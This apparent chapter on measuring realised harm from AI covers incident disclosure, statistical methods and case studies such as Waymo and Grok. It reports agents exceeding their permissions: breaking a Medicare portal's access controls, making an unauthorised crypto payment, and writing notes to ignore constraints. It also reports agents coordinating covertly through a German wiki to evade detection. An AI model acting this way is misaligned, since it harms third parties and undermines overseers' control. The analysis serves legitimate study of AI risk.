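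An earlier case shows how a company that prefers to report novel incidents can leave out ones that affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that researchers and journalists revealed this before the company did. OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, according to a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still decide to leave a case out.

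The 19 cases also include both harm and warning signs. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both involved unauthorised use of something outside the test. But a third case, in which an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints, is at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because the notes themselves hurt nobody.

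OpenAI found the first six cases during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. They therefore provide little evidence of harm to customers, such as the people whose files GPT-5.6 deleted.

Most importantly, the reports lack a measure of exposure. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which the unreleased model had left itself such instructions, and one of its researchers called this relatively infrequent. With 1,000 summaries in total, the rate would be 2.7%, which is alarming in a model that people might soon use, but with 10 million it would be about one in 370,000.

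The published cases are probably a tiny fraction of the total. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Even if only 10,000 of the incidents were OpenAI's, the 19 cases would be less than 0.2% of that number.

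Ranking developers by such lists would be wrong, because a developer that published nothing would come first. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, but that count can't be compared with the other company's 19 because the two companies chose their cases in different ways.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI has published something closer to a prevalence estimate for mental health crises. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of a crisis. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small percentage is a lot of people.

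| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The table shows how common distress is among users, but not how much of it ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to. In government surveys, about 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would see many conversations about suicide even if its product had no effect on anyone's mental health.

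OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change the results a lot when the conversations are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for suicidal planning, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The software will also miss people who hide their intentions. Adding up the weekly figures over a year could count the same person many times.

OpenAI also reported that 91% of replies from an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, according to an automated grader. Clinicians who reviewed replies counted 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Across the company's reviews of sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time.

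These grades describe the replies, not what happened to the users. A reply that takes the person seriously and gives a helpline number would get a good grade, but OpenAI's figures do not show whether the person called, felt better or was still alive a month later. The grades therefore belong with the test results for safeguards, even though they concern a very serious harm. To learn about outcomes, researchers would have to follow up with users who agreed to it, or link their accounts to health records, which would raise privacy problems.

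### Dependence on chatbots

Dependence on a chatbot is harder to count than a theft because it does not begin on a clear date. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day, then an hour, and a year later may have stopped seeing friends. No single conversation would count as an incident, and the person may well describe the chatbot as a comfort.

OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment is one attempt to count such cases, but it depends on how the company distinguishes attachment from ordinary enthusiasm. Heavy use alone is a poor indicator, since a programmer may work with a chatbot all day without being emotionally attached to it.

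Stanford HAI describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had shared in an online community. The researchers found six categories of harm, including verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and violations of privacy. They also found that some users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust the chatbot. The study is good evidence that these harms exist, but it cannot show how common they are, because people choose which conversations to share and are more likely to share shocking ones than dull ones.

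A survey that asked the same randomly chosen people every few months about their chatbot use, friendships and mood would give a better estimate of prevalence. It would still not settle whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had talked to chatbots. These lawsuits can reveal private conversations that no news database contains. But a lawsuit's account of what caused a death is only a claim, and the company usually disputes it.

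The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

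Both numbers could be correct. A system that flags 377 messages has detected a danger, and a chatbot that recommends help 100 times has done part of what its developer wanted. But we can't tell from either number whether he would have lived if the chatbot had ended the conversations or alerted his parents, or if he had never used it.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths that chatbots contribute to. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, suspect a connection and get a lawyer to take the case. Publicity about one lawsuit also encourages others, including some over much earlier deaths.

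The total number of suicides among users would not show whether chatbots affect the risk either. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the difference would be about 720 deaths a year, spread over many countries, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary yearly changes in suicide rates.

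Courts can examine a single death in much more detail, but many cases end before they do. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from several families, including the family of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died in 2024. A settlement compensates a family without establishing what caused the death, so a database that lists the death as an incident has to rely on the family's allegations.

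## Linking a fall in harm to one measure

To decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death, a court has to consider what would have happened without it. A developer that credits a safeguard with preventing harm makes the same kind of claim about all its users at once. The quantity it needs is

harm reduction = expected harm without the measure − expected harm with it

Counting the harm that still happens once the measure is in place gives a rough value for the second term. The first term describes something that did not happen, so someone has to estimate it. The definition uses the word "expected" because luck also affects the count. If a filter lowers the expected number of fraud victims from 50 to 45 a month, about one month in four will still have 50 or more victims.

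### Finding a comparison

The most reliable estimate comes from a randomised holdback, in which the developer leaves the measure off for a small group chosen at random. Suppose a developer has 20 million accounts and switches on its fraud filter for all but a random 5% of them. In the following month, the 1 million accounts without the filter have 100 frauds. The other 19 million have 1,140, or 60 per million. The filter therefore prevents about 40 frauds per million accounts, or about 760 across the 19 million accounts that had it. The 95% confidence interval for that total is wide, from about 380 to 1,140, because the group without the filter had only 100 frauds.

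Random selection makes the two groups alike except for the filter and chance differences, but the method also assumes that the groups do not affect each other. A scammer with thirty accounts may notice that one of them has no filter and send every request through it. Fraud would then rise in the holdback group and fall in the other, so the filter would seem more effective than it is. Putting all of a business customer's accounts in the same group reduces this problem.

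In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the measure, but at different times. The developer might switch on its filter in ten countries, one a week, and compare the countries that have it with those that don't yet. The comparison is most reliable if the order is random. A developer would naturally start where fraud is worst, but it then has to assume that, without the filter, fraud in those countries would have changed in the same way as elsewhere. Chance differences are also much more likely to distort a comparison of ten countries than one of 20 million accounts.

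Researchers using difference in differences compare the change in harm in a place that got the measure with the change in a place that did not. The measure does not have to be assigned at random. In an invented example, a developer launches a filter in Canada but not in Australia.

| Frauds per 100 million requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (filter) | 200 | 150 | −50 |
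| Australia (no filter) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Difference | | | −40 |

Something other than the filter, perhaps a police operation, lowered fraud in Australia by 10. If it had the same effect in Canada, the Canadian rate without the filter would have been 190, and the filter's effect is 190 − 150 = 40. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers can't check it for the months after the launch, but they can check whether the two countries' rates moved together beforehand. They also have to choose whether to assume an equal absolute fall or an equal percentage fall. Australia's fall was 10%, and a 10% fall in Canada would have left a rate of 180, which makes the filter's effect 30.

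If there is no comparison group, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and compares it with what happened. Suppose fraud has been rising by 10 cases a month and reaches 150, then falls to 140 in the month after the launch. Extending the trend gives 160, so the estimated effect is 20 fewer cases that month. The method assumes the trend would have continued and nothing else important changed around the same date.

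A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 10, because it assumes that harm would have stayed at its old level. This often overstates the effect, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever they do.

### What else changes at the same time

AI developers usually change several things at once. After a scandal, a company may add a filter, ban accounts and retrain its model in the same week, and only a randomised design can then separate the effects. Testing two safeguards this way takes four groups (neither, only the first, only the second, and both), and testing five takes 32.

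Replacing a model causes a similar problem. If a developer launches a filter together with a new model, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of both. The new model may refuse more fraudulent requests even without the filter, or it may write more convincing scams. Running the filter on the old model for a few weeks first would help separate the two effects.

User growth can lower a rate of harm without making anyone safer. Suppose 1 million early users commit 100 frauds a month, and another 1 million people join who commit 20. The rate falls from 100 per million users to 60, although the early users commit as many frauds as before. Researchers can avoid mistaking this fall for an improvement in safety by following the same users over time or comparing groups that joined in the same month.

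Attackers also adapt. A filter might stop 400 frauds in its first month, 200 in its second and 50 in its third, as scammers learn how to word their requests. A developer that multiplied the first month's figure by twelve would claim to prevent 4,800 frauds a year, several times the likely number.

### Misuse that moves elsewhere

A safeguard can also move harm to another product, which the developer cannot detect from its own records. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combined software made for testing an organisation's defences with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

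Both routes undermine a developer's figures. An open model can run on the attacker's own computer, where its developer cannot see or block anything. Resold access appears in a developer's logs, but under the name of whoever holds the account. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had halved the number of hackers among its customers, even if British organisations were suffering more attacks than ever.

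The NCSC's account does not prove that safeguards drove attackers to open models. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that free hacking tools such as Artex and Cairn appeared in the same year, which could explain the rise without any displacement. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers retrain open models to suit their intelligence needs, which they might do even if commercial models had no safeguards. Showing displacement would require evidence that attackers used a commercial model until a safeguard stopped them, then switched to an open one.

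*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for displacement after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images of real people, shut down.

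The study counted weekly posts on three other sites and used synthetic control, a refinement of difference in differences that uses a weighted mixture of several comparison groups rather than a single one. The groups were sections of the same site with other kinds of pornography. The researchers chose the weights so that the mixture closely matched the deepfake section's activity before the two events, and treated the mixture's later activity as the counterfactual.

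Over the next 23 weeks, the deepfake section of one site received an average of 737 more posts a week than its mixture. The AI section of a second site received 103 more, and a board on the anonymous forum 4chan devoted mostly to requests for such images received 3,294 more. As a check, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis for each of the other sections as if it had been the target of the events. On all three sites, the real target differed most from its mixture. The 4chan result is limited evidence, because with only ten sections the target would come first by chance 10% of the time.

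The results are good evidence that the law and the shutdown did not suppress deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. Better image generators would also have raised the number of posts in the deepfake sections, while hardly affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison. On the first site, the rise began in mid-March, well before the vote and close to a British deadline for websites to assess their illegal content. Because the vote and the shutdown were only a week apart, the study could not separate their effects.

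Relocation alone probably cannot explain the increase either, even if MrDeepfakes was much busier towards the end. The site had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week, which is less than a fifth of the increase on just the first site.

### Dividing the credit

Even a developer with perfect data may be unable to say how much harm each of its safeguards prevented. Suppose harm is 100 units with no safeguards, 40 with safeguard A alone, 50 with B alone and 20 with both. A alone prevents 60 units and B alone prevents 50, but together they prevent only 80, because either one would stop the same 30 units. The credit each safeguard gets therefore depends on which one the developer counts first.

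| | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 60 | 20 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 50 |
| Average of both orders | 45 | 35 |

The bottom row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages each contributor's added effect over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. The credits add up to the total, two contributors with identical effects get equal credit, and one that never makes a difference gets none. These properties make it attractive for dividing a bonus between the teams behind A and B.

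However, the 45 is a poor guide to decisions about A. If the developer switched off A today, harm would rise by 30, from 20 to 50. If another company with no safeguards installed A, its harm would fall by 60. To inform readers, a developer should publish both figures and explain why they differ.

The average also depends on how the company divides its safeguards. Suppose it installs a second copy of A that stops the same requests. Harm stays at 20, but the team behind A now gets more credit, 25 for each copy or 50 in total, and B's credit falls from 35 to 30.

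Calculating Shapley values for two safeguards requires the level of harm under each of four combinations, including using neither. Ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations, and no developer will ever have run most of them on real users. Any Shapley value for realised harm is therefore likely to rest on a model or on test results.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a measure of exposure and a comparison group, both of which most claims about AI safety lack. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They had about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, 82% fewer than the 2.34 for human drivers, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Over the whole distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars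 had about 180, a difference Waymo puts at 841.

The 180 is a count, while the 1,020 is an estimate that Waymo bases on police records from the areas where its cars operate, adjusted for location and road type and excluding freeways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company also applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, because people do not report every minor crash to the police. The correction raises the estimate for human drivers, but without it the reduction would still be about 75%.

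Other differences are harder to correct for. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and its areas get hardly any snow. Its cars also often drive empty between rides, with nobody inside to injure, so they should have fewer injury crashes per mile even if they drive no better than a person.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general result. It analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction did not hold in Austin, where Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

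There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than average human drivers do in these areas. But the comparison measures the effect of the entire system, including the sensors, the software, the maps and the fact that the cars are new. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. If people driving equally new cars with automatic brakes would have had 600 injury crashes over the same distance, the car would account for about half of the 841-crash reduction and the automated driver for the other half. To find the real split, researchers would need crash rates for people driving such cars on the same streets.

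Waymo could test a single measure, such as a new program for detecting pedestrians, by installing it in a random half of its cars. But injury crashes are too rare for a quick answer. The company added about 50 million miles in its latest quarter, which at its usual rate means about 34 injury crashes, or 17 in each half of the fleet. If the new program prevented a third of the crashes in its half, the result would be roughly 17 against 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

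Waymo could count milder events instead. It reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, under a rule that covers any physical contact. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* notes that 43% of its collisions changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour. A measure that prevents many such bumps might not make pedestrians any safer.

### When there is no comparison group

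Often a developer has already launched a measure everywhere and has nothing suitable to compare it with. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation expert, developed contribution analysis for such cases around 2000. Evaluators use it to judge whether they can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result, rather than to estimate how much of the result it caused.

The evaluator first writes down, step by step, how the measure is supposed to work and what else could have caused the same result. The evaluator then collects evidence on each step and each rival explanation, and writes an account of what probably happened. Sceptics look for the weakest parts of the account, and the evaluator gathers more evidence on those. The claim that the measure contributed to the fall in harm stands if the expected steps occurred in the expected order and the rival explanations cannot account for the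 result by themselves.

Contribution analysis is open to abuse because a skilled writer can find a plausible story for almost any outcome. A developer should therefore state before the launch what evidence would count against its measure, and let someone else judge the result. The method also doesn't show how many victims were spared, so a company that uses it should not claim a number.

### Grok's sexualised images

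The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are a good test for this approach. Grok has its own account on Musk's social network X, where it posts the images that users request. In late December 2025 users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in real photos. Several events followed in quick succession:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December | X introduces a feature for altering photos |
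| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14–15 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing |

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated conservatively that 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, but its figure included sexualised images of men and children. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images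 Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day of posts and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that this was 85% of Grok's output.

These estimates use different definitions and cover different days, so comparing one researcher's "before" figure with another's "after" figure could show almost any change. The European nonprofit AI Forensics provides both figures. In its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

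The paywall is one possible explanation. Verified users requested 22% of the images before it and practically all of them afterwards. If they had kept making the same requests, the paywall would have cut the number of images by 78%, but about half of the rest would still have shown people in minimal attire. For the paywall alone to bring that share down to 10%, only 10% of verified users' images could have shown people in minimal attire before it, compared with 65% of everyone else's. That is possible but seems unlikely.

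The one count from just after the paywall comes from an unsigned news summary and deserves little weight. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash* attributes to Oh a figure of about 1,500 harmful images an hour, or 60% of Grok's public output. If this is right, the paywall may have reduced the number of harmful images by more than three quarters, but most of what Grok posted was still harmful.

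The craze may also have faded by itself. Musk's post had drawn a huge crowd, and many people probably lost interest after a few days. Others may have stopped because Musk warned on 3 January that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Either explanation could account for fewer requests, but not for Grok responding differently to the same request. *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports that researchers at Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection tools, found such a difference. Grok was refusing more often, even for paying users, and sometimes produced a toned-down image or just described a scene. X had therefore changed how Grok responded as well as who could use it.

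It is much harder to say which change mattered most. The second AI Forensics sample dates from 13–14 January, so most or all of it came before X announced its block on editing photos. X may have switched the block on earlier, or unannounced changes may have lowered the share. Copyleaks thought X was trying several mechanisms at once. Its *Follow-Up* (2026) had already noted on 6 January that X seemed to be limiting some prompts and that users were getting around this by rewording them. The evidence supports giving X's changes as a whole much of the credit for the lower share, but not singling out the block announced on 14 January.

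The fall on X also doesn't show that abuse fell by as much. Conger and colleagues observed that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which a count of bikini images would miss. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. In February, Reuters reporters found that the chatbot still made sexualised images even after they warned it that the pictures would humiliate the people in them (*Grok still produces sexualized images*, Irish Examiner).

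Nobody outside the company knows how many users moved to the app or to other sites. During Oh's count, five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour. Counting the same sites again in late January would have shown whether they had gained what X had lost. But even if every user had moved to Grok's app, harm might have fallen somewhat, because an image on X can appear directly below a woman's own post, where her friends and colleagues see it.

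Comparing a chatbot with others requires data on exposure. CIR's *Grok'd* infers that even basic safeguards can work from the far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana. That may be true, but Grok posts its images in public and the other two do not, so abuse of them would be less visible even if it were equally common.

X's own records could settle much of this, because they should show how many requests Grok received each day, how many it refused and when engineers made each change. Ofcom has used its legal powers to collect information from X, but in October 2026 it was still deciding whether the company had complied with its duties.

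### Objections to experiments

X could have produced a much better estimate by applying its block to a random half of accounts. Few people would defend that, because the other half would still have been able to undress strangers, including children. The same objection applies to any holdback. In the fraud example, leaving 1 million accounts without a filter led to about 40 extra frauds in a month, and the victims had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

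The objection is decisive where the harm is grave and the safeguard very likely works, but weaker where nobody knows whether the safeguard works. Doctors face the same problem with new drugs, and generally accept randomised trials as long as experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A useless filter also does damage, because it blocks honest users and gives managers a reason not to look for something better. Without a holdback, the developer might keep such a filter for years.

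Developers can also choose designs that leave fewer people unprotected. They can compare a new filter with the old one rather than with no filter. If they already plan to introduce a filter country by country, randomizing the order adds no delay on average. They can also run a new filter on every request without blocking anything and record what it would have blocked, although this doesn't show what people do after a refusal. In studies like the biology trial described earlier, the participants have agreed to take part.

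A holdback need not delay a company that wants to respond to a new criminal trick within hours, though the other common objection to trials is that they take months. Software can select 5% of accounts at random in seconds, and the company can protect the other 95% immediately. Fraud reports take just as long to arrive with any other design.

A more serious difficulty is that the result may soon be out of date. An estimate from March may no longer hold in June, when the developer has a new model and scammers have new methods. Permanently withholding the measure from a small group would keep the estimate current but leave some people exposed indefinitely. A better compromise is to repeat short trials after major changes, with an outside reviewer who can stop a trial early if the unprotected group suffers too much harm.

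A company that has to act everywhere at once can still make its measures easier to evaluate by introducing them a few days apart where that is safe, recording the exact time of each change, and keeping daily counts from before and after. If X had published such a record, outsiders might have been able to separate the effect of the paywall from that of the block on editing. Even perfect records would be of little use for evaluating measures against attacks that could kill thousands of people, because there are too few such attacks to compare.

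## Delays and rare disasters

Disasters are too rare for a developer to learn much from counting them. More common harms can be counted, but the figures often arrive after the developer has replaced the model that caused the harm.

The lag between safety work and its visible effect has four parts. The table gives invented durations for the fraud filter.

| Part of the lag | In the fraud example | Time |
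|---|---|---|
| Research to deployed measure | Engineers start in January and switch the filter on in June | 5 months |
| Deployment to effect | Scams already under way keep finding victims until August | 2 months |
| Harm to discovery | Victims notice their losses and tell their banks | 1 month |
| Discovery to publication | The banks publish their next fraud figures | 6 months |

Work that begins in January 2027 would first show up in the statistics in March 2028. A report that prints a year's safety spending beside that year's harm is therefore comparing two largely unrelated figures.

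The first two parts vary widely. Anthropic set its goal for an automated jailbreak finder in February 2026 and reached it in October, whereas a company can ban an account in seconds. A filter takes effect with the next request, but a fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded. Outsiders can rarely tell when these steps happened. Two OpenAI cases from 2026 provide unusually exact dates for the last two parts.

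### Posts on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board to pass each other answers to timed research tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) give most of the dates, which outside researchers pieced together from the site's edit history.

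| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first posts on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 21 June | Someone browses the site from OpenAI's own network |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
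| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The public learned of the posts 103 days after they began. It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Visits from OpenAI's network led the researchers to think it discovered the posts in June, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). If so, discovery took 28 days and publication another 75. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say when it learned of the episode, and Reuters' sources said only that staff had known for weeks. If staff found out on 5 August, for example, discovery took 73 days and publication another 30.

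OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach much faster, the day after discovering it on 19 July. According to SiliconANGLE, the company handled that breach as a security incident but treated the wiki posts as a research matter, to be written up in documents such as system cards. This probably explains most of the difference in publication time.

Unreliable dates make it hard to use incident databases to look up such lags. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the wiki case, with different start dates. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A researcher who trusted the first entry would conclude that the posts had stayed secret for more than three years.

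### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time.

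| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into non-public parts of the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told by this date |
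| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

Discovering the breach took up to 54 days, warning Services Australia took another 29, and publication took 14 more, for a total of 97. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using one time zone for both dates gives 83 days.

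The 54 days could easily have been much longer. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old training and evaluation records. Australia's own systems also missed it, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). If that is right, the company would now discover a similar breach within hours.

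ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking matters because an early notice may be wrong, but a month of checking did not prevent an error. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, while its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

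OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This is especially true for the owner of a damaged system. Services Australia could not repair a hole in its server that it did not know about, and others could have used the hole in the meantime. The case for delay is stronger for public announcements, which also inform hackers, so these could wait until the repair is finished. Developers should therefore report the date they told the people affected by each incident and the date they told everyone else.

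OpenAI's reporting framework, published in September, sets targets for part of this lag. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the targets are six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. More complex cases have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware reports that these include cases affecting a third party, although OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Some laws set their own deadlines, but the voluntary framework sets none for the cases most likely to involve realised harm.

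### Late reports and replaced models

Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach under 18 June, which is sensible for anyone studying when incidents happen. But a reader who looked up June's incidents in July or August would not have found it.

Suppose exactly 100 incidents happen every month. The public learns of 20% of them by the end of the same month, 50% by the end of the next, 80% a month later and all of them after that. A chart drawn at the end of September would show this:

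| Month | Incidents that happened | Incidents known by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 100 |
| July | 100 | 80 |
| August | 100 | 50 |
| September | 100 | 20 |

The chart shows a fall of 80% although nothing has changed. A developer that introduced a safeguard in July could take credit for the entire fall.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when laboratories report infections late, and they correct for it with a method called nowcasting. They divide each recent count by the share of cases they expect to know about by then. Dividing September's 20 incidents by 0.2 gives the correct total of 100. This works only while the delays stay the same. If better monitoring raised the share of incidents known within the first month to 40%, September's count would be 40, and dividing it by the old 0.2 would give a false total of 200.

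A long lag between an incident and its disclosure is a bigger problem when developers replace models quickly. Suppose a developer replaces a model after 120 days, and each incident becomes public 100 days after it happens. On the day of replacement, the public knows only about incidents from the model's first 20 days, which is a sixth of the total if incidents occur at a steady rate. If the developer replaces the model after 90 days instead, none of its incidents are public by then.

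OpenAI's cases follow this pattern. The news about the wiki came out one day after the company presented a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*. By the end of the month, OpenAI had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. The Medicare agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a customer choosing a chatbot in October could not have used that model.

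Old incidents can still be relevant to new models, particularly if the cause was outside the model. The research environment behind the Medicare breach gave agents live internet access, and any later model in the same environment would have had the same opportunity. OpenAI has since replaced live access with stored copies of web pages. Outcome data are therefore most useful if the developer states which model and safeguards were running at the time, so that readers can work out what has changed.

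### How little a clean record proves

A developer that has never had a disaster may be safe or may have been lucky. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much risk a clean record can rule out. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the chance that all go well has the same form as the chance that a series of attacks all fail:

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. If p were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

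n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* By this rule, a surgeon whose first 30 patients all survive an operation can rule out a death rate above about 10%, but can't rule out a rate of 5%.

For AI disasters, one trial could be one developer operating for one year. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years without a disaster. The nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would need about 333 years.

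If those nine had gone three years without a disaster, they would have 27 developer-years in total, and the upper bound would be about 11% a year for each company. At that rate, the group would have roughly one disaster a year on average. Three years without a disaster would therefore not rule out a risk that almost nobody would accept.

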